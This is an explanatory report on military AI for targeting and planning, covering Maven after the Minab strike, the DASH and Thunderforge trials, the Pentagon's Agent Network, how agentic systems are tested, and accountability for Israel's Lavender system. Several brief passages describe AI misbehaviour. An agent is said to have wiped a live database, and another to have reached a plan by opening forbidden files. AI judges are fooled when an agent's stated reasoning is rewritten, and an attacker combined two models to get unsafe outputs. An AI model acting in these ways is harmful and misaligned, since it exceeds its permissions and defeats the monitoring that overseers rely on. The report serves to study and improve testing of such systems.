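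The full report may not answer these questions. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that none had examined the technology used to choose the target. When it asked about a strike on 2 February 2024, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point". That answer is useful only if investigators looked for such an indication. In the Minab case, investigators would need to establish what the version of Maven in use that day displayed, to whom and when.

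### Central Command's revised checks

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's account of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more intelligence from public sources and tightened its rules for reviewing targets before a strike. Pentagon officials say that people still decide what to strike and that Maven does not add or remove targets by itself.

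Some staff had expected Maven to do this kind of checking before the strike, and the changes suggest that they expected more than the earlier version could deliver. The changes do not show that Palantir was at fault, since engineers often add safeguards after an accident that had other causes.

The new check is independent only if the AI reads sources that are not based on the target's existing record. If it compares that record with a target folder based on it, the check will add little, as in Belgrade. A recent satellite image would be much better evidence, as would the school's website and social media accounts, which were public before the strike. The additional open-source intelligence is therefore probably the most valuable change. However, many small clinics and workshops have no website, and an enemy could create a false one to protect a real base.

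The label can also bias the check. If software receives a photograph labelled "IRGC facility", it may interpret a playground as a parade ground. Central Command could reduce this risk by asking the AI to identify a building without the label, then comparing its answer with the database. It could also test the check on deliberate errors, such as known schools labelled as military sites. The public accounts mention neither precaution and give no error rate.

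Even a fairly accurate check will produce many false alarms, because most targets are what the database says they are. Suppose that five targets in a list of 1,000 are civilian buildings, and that the software flags 80 per cent of the civilian buildings and 10 per cent of the genuine targets. It would find four of the five mistakes but also flag about 100 genuine targets, so only one flag in 26 would be right. At half an hour each, analysts could examine all the flags in 52 hours, instead of the 500 needed for the whole list. But commanders who saw 25 false alarms for every real one might start to ignore them, as they reportedly ignored the warnings in February.

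The flags also need to affect what happens to a target. If a flagged target stays on the list unless somebody removes it, a rushed headquarters will strike it. Taking it off the list until somebody clears it would make a rushed headquarters more likely to leave it alone. The published descriptions of the new rules do not cover whether flagged targets stay on the list, or whether a senior officer can override a flag without giving a reason.

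Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. That restriction is sensible because the software will sometimes be wrong, but it means corrections are still made much as they were in 2019. If Maven flags a building as a school and an analyst agrees, someone still has to persuade the DIA to change the record. Until the record is changed, another command that uses the same database without Maven's new checks could find the school listed as a base.

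## AI planners and agents, and what tests of their parts can show

After the Minab strike, Central Command's staff got software that checks the data behind a target. Other software drafts the plan, including which units move, what they strike and when supplies reach them. The plan draws on results from intelligence, targeting and logistics, so an error in any of these can carry into the plan. In 2025 the US Air Force tested separate planning tools on single steps of this work. The Pentagon has since begun connecting AI tools that divide the work among themselves, and good results for each tool are weaker evidence about the connected system than about the tool itself.

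### How software produces a course of action

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes planning in four stages and suggests AI techniques for them. In mission analysis, staff work out what an order requires and what time, forces and limits they have. They then develop several courses of action, test each in a war game against the enemy's likely moves, and give the results to the commander, who chooses a course of action.

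Software could help at every stage of planning. A language model could read a division's order and pick out one brigade's task and deadline, and other models could combine maps, photographs and reports into a picture of the terrain and the enemy. A planning program could assign units to routes and tasks, and a simulation could estimate the time and losses for each plan. The staff would then start from a ranked list of options.

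The ranking depends heavily on a prediction of what the enemy will do. Park and colleagues warn that a manoeuvre plan based on a wrong prediction may fail. A war game may not expose the mistake if the simulated enemy follows the same prediction, because the game then tests every plan against the wrong opponent. An officer who plays the enemy without having seen the prediction would be a better check.

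Park and colleagues also note that few public evaluations cover a planning system from beginning to end. Most available evidence comes from trials of a single stage.

### Thunderforge

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, hired Scale AI to build a prototype planning system called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would combine Scale's AI agents with Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models. An agent is software that chooses its own steps towards a goal it is given. It can search databases, run other programs and give parts of the job to other agents. MeriTalk reported that Thunderforge's agents play out war games and refine courses of action.

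Thunderforge's first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, whose staffs plan for whole regions. Defense One (2025) listed its intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a region and making strategic assessments, so it is designed to plan supply and manoeuvre together. In June 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to try Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

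By October 2026 both commands were using it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item, reports that in independent tests planning teams with AI finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, and that their work was at least as good. The control groups make this better evidence than an officer's impression. But the item also describes a new eBook by Scale AI, and it doesn't name the organisation that ran the tests or give the number of teams. Mission analysis is also only one of four planning stages. If it takes a quarter of the planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent shortens the whole process by 9 per cent.

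### The Air Force's DASH trials

The Air Force has published more about its own trials, three short experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each of the last two, six companies and one Air Force team built planning tools, and the organisers compared the tools' results with those of human staffs.

| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
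| DASH 1 | Planning | Seven times faster with AI | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons and aircraft to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | "On par" with people, but some plans would not have worked |
| DASH 3 | Plan operations that combine air, sea, space and electronic warfare | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 per cent workable for the best tool, 48 per cent for people |

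The DASH 2 times come from Major General Robert Claude, in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Software wrote plans about 400 times faster than people, but Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a reviewer would need expertise to spot them. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, which Claude considered too short for a system intended for real use.

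The official account is more favourable. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both accounts may be right, since human staffs also make mistakes. But two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At the same error rate, 300 options would contain a hundred times as many mistakes as three.

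According to the same account, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Of the 300 options for a problem, fewer than 30 would then have been invalid, down from about 90. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each option would need two and a half hours to read all 300, whereas a staff could write three by hand in 16 minutes. In practice, software would have to discard most of the options before anyone saw them, and the Air Force would need to test that software as carefully as the software that writes the plans.

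DASH 3 took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48 per cent of the people's, a result that made headlines. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

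The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators and the software received the same 20 or so pages of background, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and the operators forgot some of it. The operators worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data. A staff planning a familiar air strike on its own computers would probably have done much better than 48 per cent.

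The best tool also had help from its developers, who put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written descriptions for the software. The 97 per cent score therefore reflects both the tool and this preparation. Headquarters in a war rarely get such tidy data. The Army, for example, has two meanings of "black" for ammunition stocks. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores.

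The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so organisers had to announce effects such as a closed airfield. DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of sensor mistake Claude described. Still, a tool that always has missile ranges available would be valuable in real crises, which are often unfamiliar and stressful. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which seems a fair description of their use.

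Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operations. The Air Force wants to develop them into microservices, small programs that each do one job within a larger command system. Its model of battle planning has 13 steps, one of which is producing courses of action. If a separate program did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and nobody caught the mistakes, all 13 steps would be right about 67 per cent of the time (0.97¹³). The real figure could be higher, because people would catch some mistakes. The calculation also assumes that 13 correct steps produce a correct plan, which may not be true with agents.

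### The Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a much broader project. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon is developing the network with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The companies named are Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller firm whose software coordinates agents. MeriTalk lists operational planning and predictive targeting among the intended uses. The office that oversees Maven is in charge, and its programmes have continued under its new name, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

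According to the announcement, the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". A person may well make every final choice, but an agent that reads thousands of reports and presents three options has already decided what to leave out. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent shares in the decision when it chooses which sources to search, because that choice limits what the commander can consider.

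Many Pentagon offices were starting to use agents and letting staff build their own, according to an intelligence security official cited in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). The official, who does not work on the network, called monitoring each agent's performance a major challenge and expected that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The article also cites a company whose agent wiped a live database.

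The Pentagon also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout the network's development and use. It did not say who would run the tests or what the agents must achieve to pass.

### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly American, British and NATO. For each practice, they asked what must be true of a system for the result to be meaningful. They identified eight such assumptions and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

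| What tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | An agent chooses what to look up |
| The set of connected tools and databases is fixed | Agents can gain new tools and partners after approval |
| Repeated runs are comparable | A small early difference can change every later step |
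| A result stays valid until someone changes the system | An agent's memory can change its behaviour without an update |
| The objective stays the same | An agent may reorder its priorities as events change |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents may work faster than a person can follow |

Testers who sort an AI system's proposals into classes may group proposals that carry very different risks. For example, a system that reassigns units might propose moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and also propose taking away the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester might class both as "unit reassignment" and examine only the first. The test would be accurate, but it would not reveal that the system could leave the attack unprotected.

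The weak point in an assurance case is usually the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The evidence can be accurate and the claim sensible, but the test conditions may differ too much from those in the field. A programme could then complete all its required tests without good reason to trust the result.

Richard and colleagues ran no experiments for their review, so they inferred most of these weaknesses from how agents work and how the test methods are described. They interviewed only about a dozen experts, whom they found through personal contacts. Secret programmes may already use better methods, and testers often have practical skills that never appear in a manual. The review also leaves the supervision problem for later research. Its findings are a good list of what a tester should worry about, but they cannot establish that any particular military system is unsafe.

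### Why composability weakens

When engineers join two conventional programs, they agree in advance what data the programs will exchange. An artillery log might send its shell count as a whole number from 0 to 1,000. A tester can try 0, 1,000 and a few impossible values, and then be fairly confident about how the receiving program will behave.

Agents often send each other ordinary sentences. A supply agent might write that a battery "should be in good shape by early morning", and a strike agent has to interpret that. Testers may have tried the strike agent on hundreds of clear reports but never on that sentence. Their tests would then cover inputs that the agent may not receive in the field. Testers also cannot predict how the whole system will behave from a diagram of its connections, because the agents create some of those connections as they work.

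Richard and colleagues describe four ways in which this can cause trouble.

**Emergence** is group behaviour that nobody can trace to one agent. For example, a supply agent might learn that a planning agent answers urgent requests sooner, and start marking more of its requests as urgent. If other agents do the same, the label no longer shows which requests are urgent, and an artillery battery that has run out of shells has to wait, even though each agent has adapted sensibly to the others. Testers cannot simply try to eliminate emergence, because it may also let a group of agents solve a problem that none could solve alone.

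**Joint inconsistency** occurs when outputs that are valid separately contradict each other once combined. No test of a single agent can find this defect, because it does not exist until the outputs are combined.

**Propagation** is the spread of an error from agent to agent, often with growing authority. Each agent may drop some of the doubt until the last one reports a "confirmed threat", just as recognition software may pass on the word "launcher" without its 62 per cent confidence score. Richard and colleagues find that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are arranged than on the error itself. In a long chain, each agent may see only the previous agent's wording. If the last agent must open the original image, the group has a chance to correct the error.

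**Configuration** is how the agents are connected. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of coordinating software affected performance about as much as the choice of AI model. If so, the Pentagon would have reason to retest a planning system after rearranging its agents, even if it kept the same models.

In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), an attacker got unsafe outputs from each of two models less than 3 per cent of the time, but succeeded 43 per cent of the time by using them together. This shows that testing two models separately can badly underestimate the danger of combining them. The figure does not estimate how often a military planning system would fail, because the attacker chose the combination to cause harm.

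### Three sound plans that clash

A review by Richard and colleagues describes a planning system in which a coordinating agent assigns supply, strike and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each returns a good plan, but the three plans assume different force positions and times. The review gives no figures, so the positions and times used here are invented.

A brigade's helicopters must fly past an enemy radar at 07:00, and a rocket battery must destroy the radar first. The battery is at Norwick with empty launchers. The radar is 45 kilometres away and the rockets reach only 40, so the battery has to fire from Elmsby, which is 30 kilometres from the radar and 45 minutes' drive from Norwick.

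| Agent | Plan | Assumption about the battery | Reason for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Load rockets from 04:00 to 05:30 | It stays at Norwick until 05:30 | The trucks cannot arrive before 04:00 |
| Strike | Fire at 05:00 | It is at Elmsby, fully loaded, by 05:00 | Darkness hides the launchers until 05:20 |
| Collection | Photograph the radar at 05:30 to confirm the target | It fires at 06:00 | The drone's camera needs daylight |

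Each plan fits the brigade's order and would pass a test on its own. The trucks carry enough rockets, the radar is within range of Elmsby, and the drone is available. But the plans can't be carried out together, because at 05:00 the battery would still be loading at Norwick, too far away to hit the radar. Even if it could fire on time, it would be firing half an hour before anyone had confirmed the target.

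The coordinating agent's neat summary could easily obscure this, for example by saying "The battery will load at Norwick, then strike the radar from Elmsby before dawn. A drone will photograph the site at 05:30." A tired officer might assume the photograph was meant to show the damage, when the collection agent had planned it as the last check before the strike.

One workable plan is for the battery to finish loading at 05:30, reach Elmsby at 06:15 and fire at 06:30, after a drone has taken a fresh photograph. But the launchers would be firing in daylight. If concealment matters more, the battery could leave at 04:15 with a sixth of its rockets and fire in the dark, without the photograph. A commander has to choose between these risks, but the three separate plans don't show that choice.

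In the duplicate-target example, every tool relied on one faulty list, but here each agent has its facts right, so cleaning the data would not help. In a human staff, the logistics officer would probably hear somebody say "05:00" and object that the trucks would still be unloading. Richard and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which the coordinating agent takes over the staff's conversations and the staff lose the checks that came with them.

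Testing the agents together would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of the three agents can produce 20 acceptable plans, a tester has 60 plans to examine separately and 8,000 ways to combine them. Engineers often test every pair of options instead of every full combination, which would reduce the 8,000 tests here to 400. Those tests would find the clash between supply and strike, since it involves only two plans. They might miss a problem that arises only when all three agents choose particular plans. Nobody has yet confirmed that such problems are rare among agents.

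Tests of the whole system must also account for chance, because the same agents may produce different plans from the same order. Richard and colleagues cite a study of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, in which the reported benefits of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs. Suppose that rearranging the agents raises the share of workable plans from 80 to 83 per cent. A tester would need about 2,600 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement by the usual standard of statistical significance.

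### Narrower claims that testers can support

Richard and colleagues think testers can still justify narrower claims than "this planning system is safe". Many of the methods are new, and nobody has validated them in military command, but several would have caught the clash at Norwick or helped explain it.

The simplest claim covers a bounded mission, for example that the system can plan resupply and rocket fire for one brigade, in a mapped area, up to 24 hours ahead, using a fixed list of data sources. Makers of self-driving cars set similar limits on roads, weather and speed. Testers can then sample situations within the limits and count how many they have covered. War is harder to bound than driving because an enemy will try to create situations that nobody tested. The system would therefore need a reliable way to detect when it has left its limits and hand the work back to people.

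Software can also check an agent's proposal before anyone acts on it. Two rules would have stopped the 05:00 strike: a unit cannot be in two places at once, and a photograph confirming the target must come before the strike. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a system obeys rules this precise, although nobody can prove that a plan fulfils "the commander's intent". To apply the rules, the software needs each plan's places and times as data. If another language model extracts them from written plans, it may add its own mistakes.

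Testers should examine the steps an agent took as well as its final answer, because an agent may reach a good plan by opening forbidden files or making a lucky guess. People cannot read thousands of records of these steps, so developers often use a second AI model as a judge. This is risky if an enemy can influence what the judge reads. In one study that the review cites, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. AI judges are useful for finding records that a person should read, but they are not yet reliable enough to approve a system.

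A single successful demonstration is very weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because its behaviour can vary between runs. To measure this variation, testers give the agent the same order many times, starting each run with the same software, tools and memory. If it fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. Testers need about 300 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

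A record of where each piece of information came from would help an investigator find out why the strike agent chose 05:00, if it also showed which outputs depended on that information. As with the logs missing from the first NGC2 prototype, nobody can add these records afterwards. Even a complete record shows only what the agent had read, so investigators may need a further test to find out which item changed its decision.

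Replay makes such a test possible. The system saves every answer an agent receives from models, databases and other tools. Investigators later rerun the agent with the saved answers, changing one to see whether the plan changes. If they replaced "in good shape by early morning" with "loading until 05:30" and the strike moved to 06:30, they would have good evidence that the vague sentence caused the clash. Replay covers only what the system saved, so they could still reach the wrong conclusion if a message is missing.

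Testers can also plant an error, such as a changed time in the supply plan, and follow it through the other agents to see which of them detect it. This directly measures how errors spread. False targets could have tested the Belgrade reviewers in a similar way.

Test results for agents should expire. An agent that keeps notes from one shift to the next may pass on its own guesses alongside the facts, and the officer who takes over may be unable to tell them apart. The system's behaviour can drift in this way while its version number stays the same. Approval could end after a fixed period, when behaviour moves outside the range that testers measured, or when a new agent joins, because "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" (Reid and colleagues, 2025, quoted in the review).

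Engineers could detect drift by keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it some of the same orders as the system in use. If their outputs began to differ, testers would investigate. Armed forces would have to decide in advance what happens when approval expires during a battle, since a commander is unlikely to switch off a useful planner just because its approval has expired. Richard and colleagues suggest making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty, which would at least ensure that somebody had to make that decision.

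### US and British test rules

The United States already has binding rules for testing military AI, set out in two Department of Defense documents that took effect on 9 December 2024. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general policy for operational tests, which examine how equipment performs in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems in particular. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds advice on the earlier tests that developers carry out. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks describe how to do it.

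Requiring tests of AI systems is useful, but working out how to test them is harder. The Department of Defense office responsible for developmental testing describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that technical measurements of a module or a system may not match its performance in operations.

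Britain's reforms are at an earlier stage. The Ministry of Defence's *Future Advantage Through Evaluation (FATE)* (2024), updated in January 2026, is a basis for consultation, shared "without prejudice or commitment". The ministry wants evidence from "operationally-representative conditions". For a group of agents, those conditions should include the other agents, the memories they have built up and an enemy who tries to deceive them. The ministry aims to have the main parts of its new test system ready by the early 2030s, but funding depends on a wider investment plan, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*.

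In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence also began to review its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) repeats the government's aim of making defence regulation "as permissive and simple as possible". A simple rule could still be strict, such as one requiring every approval to have an expiry date. Planning software that only advises a commander might fall outside the review, even though its plan could direct many uncrewed vehicles.

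### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

American rules also need people to enforce them. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the AI manual, oversees tests that the armed services carry out on their own weapons. In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's budget was cut by almost 80 per cent, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

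Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient. Congress's auditors found in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported the auditors' warning that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires of it, according to CBS News.

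In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track scheme for prototypes and early fielding, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office's staff feared that the services could use such schemes to avoid legally required tests. The announcement of Agent Network does not mention whether the office will oversee it.

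Expiry dates on approvals would add to the work. If approval for each of 100 AI systems lasted 90 days, somebody would have to review about 400 renewals a year, or 13 for every civilian post left in the office. The services could do most of the testing themselves, and software could repeat many of the runs. But independent reviewers would still have to decide whether the tests covered the right combinations of agents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports a warning from William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, that the services' own testers may lack the influence to get faults fixed.

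Reviewers also need earlier test results, because they cannot tell whether an agent has drifted without knowing how it behaved when it was approved. The office relies on a contractor to manage its digital test data, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build its own repository. GAO also suggested that the office might need more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes.

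## Who is responsible for a decision made through linked systems

When testing misses a fault and a system hurts someone, it is harder to determine who is responsible if several people and programs each supplied part of the decision. Israel's targeting in Gaza is a useful case because officers have described the parts separately, although the Israeli military disputes much of their account.

### Lavender and the steps after it

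Most of the public evidence comes from *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war described a program called Lavender. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings. According to an earlier +972 report cited by The Conversation, the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically".

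Lavender only produced names. Other software linked each person to a family home, and a tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when the person seemed to have arrived there. The military also had to choose a bomb and set a limit on how many civilians it was prepared to kill.

| Step | What the officers said | What the Israeli military said |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking people | Lavender's scores decided who became a target | It has no such kill list, and AI tools only assist officers |
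| Checking a name | An officer took about 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| Locating the person | Software watched for the target to enter the family home | It attacks only military targets, and Hamas hides among civilians |
| Limiting civilian deaths | A fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 applied to every junior militant | It weighs the military advantage and expected harm for each target |
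| Choosing a bomb | Junior militants got unguided bombs, to save guided ones | It devotes "vast resources" to minimising harm to civilians |

The officers' accounts agree on the main steps but not on the dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, and added most of the names to the tracking tools after that. Fortune (2024) reported the same findings and noted that +972 had shared the accounts with The Guardian, so the wide coverage still depends on the same officers.

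Both sides may be partly right. Orders may have required an independent examination that officers under pressure did not carry out. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of who opened which evidence before each approval, but it has not released any.

Phone data may also have linked these strikes to troop movements. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a tool that used signals from mobile phone masts to monitor whether residents had left an area. Its release *Gaza* says that this tool and Where's Daddy? apparently helped inform targeting and troop movements, and that phone locations are too inaccurate for such decisions. If a family's phone batteries died, the family might appear to have left, and that error could encourage both a strike on their street and an advance through it.

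### What the 90 per cent test covered

Before the army approved automatic use of the lists, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. For a random sample of 300, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. The sample was therefore large enough to give a useful estimate of Lavender's accuracy, but only for the settings in use at the time.

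On days with too few targets, officers lowered the score at which Lavender marked a person as a target. The program then marked more people, including police and civil defence workers, so the share of mistakes probably rose. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same broad definition of a Hamas operative, they would have counted some of these mistakes as correct.

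The sample also tested only affiliation, but a strike depended too on who had the phone and whether he was at home. According to B., a senior officer, the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking for a male voice could not catch this. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three things is true 90 per cent of the time: the name is right, the phone is with the right person, and that person is still at home when the bomb lands. If the errors are independent, all three are true in only 73 per cent of strikes.

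### How munition stocks could affect civilians

The officers said guided bombs were expensive and in short supply. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people", one told +972. A guided "floor bomb" could do less damage to the rest of a building, whereas an unguided bomb usually destroyed the whole house. Officers therefore spared junior militants in tower blocks but could bomb those in buildings with only a few floors, which put families there in more danger. One officer said the army stopped these strikes mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

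In a hypothetical case, the limit for a strike is 15 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would probably kill four civilians and an unguided bomb 14. Both are within the limit, so an officer who checks only the limit has no reason to prefer the guided bomb, and the choice depends on the stock figures. If an unguided bomb were used because the inventory had missed a delivery of guided bombs, ten more civilians would probably die because of a logistics error, but the targeting record would show a strike within the rules.

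The limit also depends on an accurate count of the people inside. +972 reported that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household. If it counted 12 people in a house where 18 were sleeping, the strike would wrongly pass a limit of 15.

US intelligence estimated that about 45 per cent of the air-dropped munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided bombs, CNN reported in December 2023. This supports the officers' claim that the air force used many such bombs, but not their explanation of why.

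In July 2023, before the war, Bloomberg reported that an Israeli system called Fire Factory calculated munition loads for approved targets, assigned the targets to aircraft and drones, and proposed a schedule. The military said that people vetted every target and plan. It is unclear whether Fire Factory had any part in choosing the unguided bombs, since that choice may have followed a standing rule.

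### Why the state answers for its forces

A state is responsible under international law for an act that is legally its own and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. Under these rules, the conduct of any organ of a state, including its armed forces, counts as the state's conduct, even if soldiers disobey orders. The Hague Convention of 1907 had already made states responsible for all acts by members of their armed forces, and neither text makes an exception for acts that result from faulty software.

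The United States would have to answer for the Minab strike whether the main fault lay in the database, the commanders' decisions or the targeting program Maven, because its own forces fired the missile. Its legal responsibility would be much the same if they had relied on a faulty map.

If one state supplies a faulty target record and an ally uses it to bomb a building, the ally is responsible for the strike. Under the International Law Commission's rules, the supplier is responsible for assisting a wrongful act only if it knew the relevant circumstances. A shared data layer could make that knowledge hard to prove, since the supplier may not know which ally is using its record.

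A state may also admit that its forces carried out a strike but deny breaking the law. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the ban on attacking civilians. But a state can breach its duty to take precautions without meaning to hit civilians. In 2004 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission held Eritrea liable for bombing a school and its neighbourhood from the air in the Ethiopian city of Mekele. It did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, but ruled that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions.

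Victims still need a court that can hear their case, and they need evidence that is usually held by the state they accuse. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more heavily on inference because the evidence was in territory that its opponent controlled. By analogy, a court might infer what happened if a government withheld its targeting logs. However, the International Court of Justice can hear disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

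### Criminal liability when knowledge is divided

Criminal law is more demanding because it punishes individuals for what they did and knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the court, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member.

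An officer who sincerely believes that a civilian is a militant does not intend to attack a civilian. Carelessness in making that mistake is not enough for the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, could be enough for a similar offence, but the International Criminal Court's judges have generally required more.

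When several people contribute to a strike, each may know only part of what would make it criminal. The table's entries on what each person knew are inferences from the officers' accounts, except for the last row, which is an assumption.

| Person | Knew | May not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | The training data included civil defence workers | Whom the army would attack |
| Officer who set the score | A lower score would mark more people outside Hamas's armed wing | Who they were |
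| Officer who approved the target | About one name in ten was wrong | Whether this name was wrong |
| Officer who chose the bomb | The estimated number of deaths | How reliable the estimate was |
| Pilot | The coordinates | Why anyone had chosen the house |

A prosecutor cannot simply combine these people's knowledge and attribute it to one of them. People who share a criminal plan can be guilty of crimes that others carry out, but staff who use the same software do not necessarily share such a plan.

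At the 10 per cent error rate, an officer who approved 20 names had an 88 per cent chance of approving at least one mistake, assuming the errors were independent. Over 1,000 names, mistakes were practically certain, even though each name was probably right. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor might apply this test to the whole series of strikes, while a defence lawyer would argue for applying it to each strike separately. The whole series seems the fairer basis for judging whoever approved the procedure, since that person decided how to handle thousands of names at once.

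Under the Rome Statute's rule of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a crime without ordering it. The rule applies if the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. Ignorance is not always a defence, because it is enough that the commander should have known.

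Linked systems make each part of this test harder to meet. The commander of a strike cell may not control the analysts who wrote a target record or the engineers who set a threshold. A warning may reach a headquarters other than the commander's. If nobody below the commander had criminal intent, there may have been no crime for the commander to prevent. Central Command's officers reportedly knew that many of their Iranian target records were old, but that does not mean they knew subordinates were about to commit a war crime.

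A senior officer who approved the entire procedure could have known about the error rate, the brief checks and the limit on civilian deaths, although no junior officer saw all three. According to +972's sources, the army authorised sweeping use of Lavender after seeing the 90 per cent result. Investigators should therefore start with the decisions that set the rules, then examine the person who approved the strike on a particular house.

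One of those rules let junior staff make decisions with very large consequences. An officer told +972 about adding some 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. If that is true, the officer had more influence over who died than many of the people who approved individual strikes.

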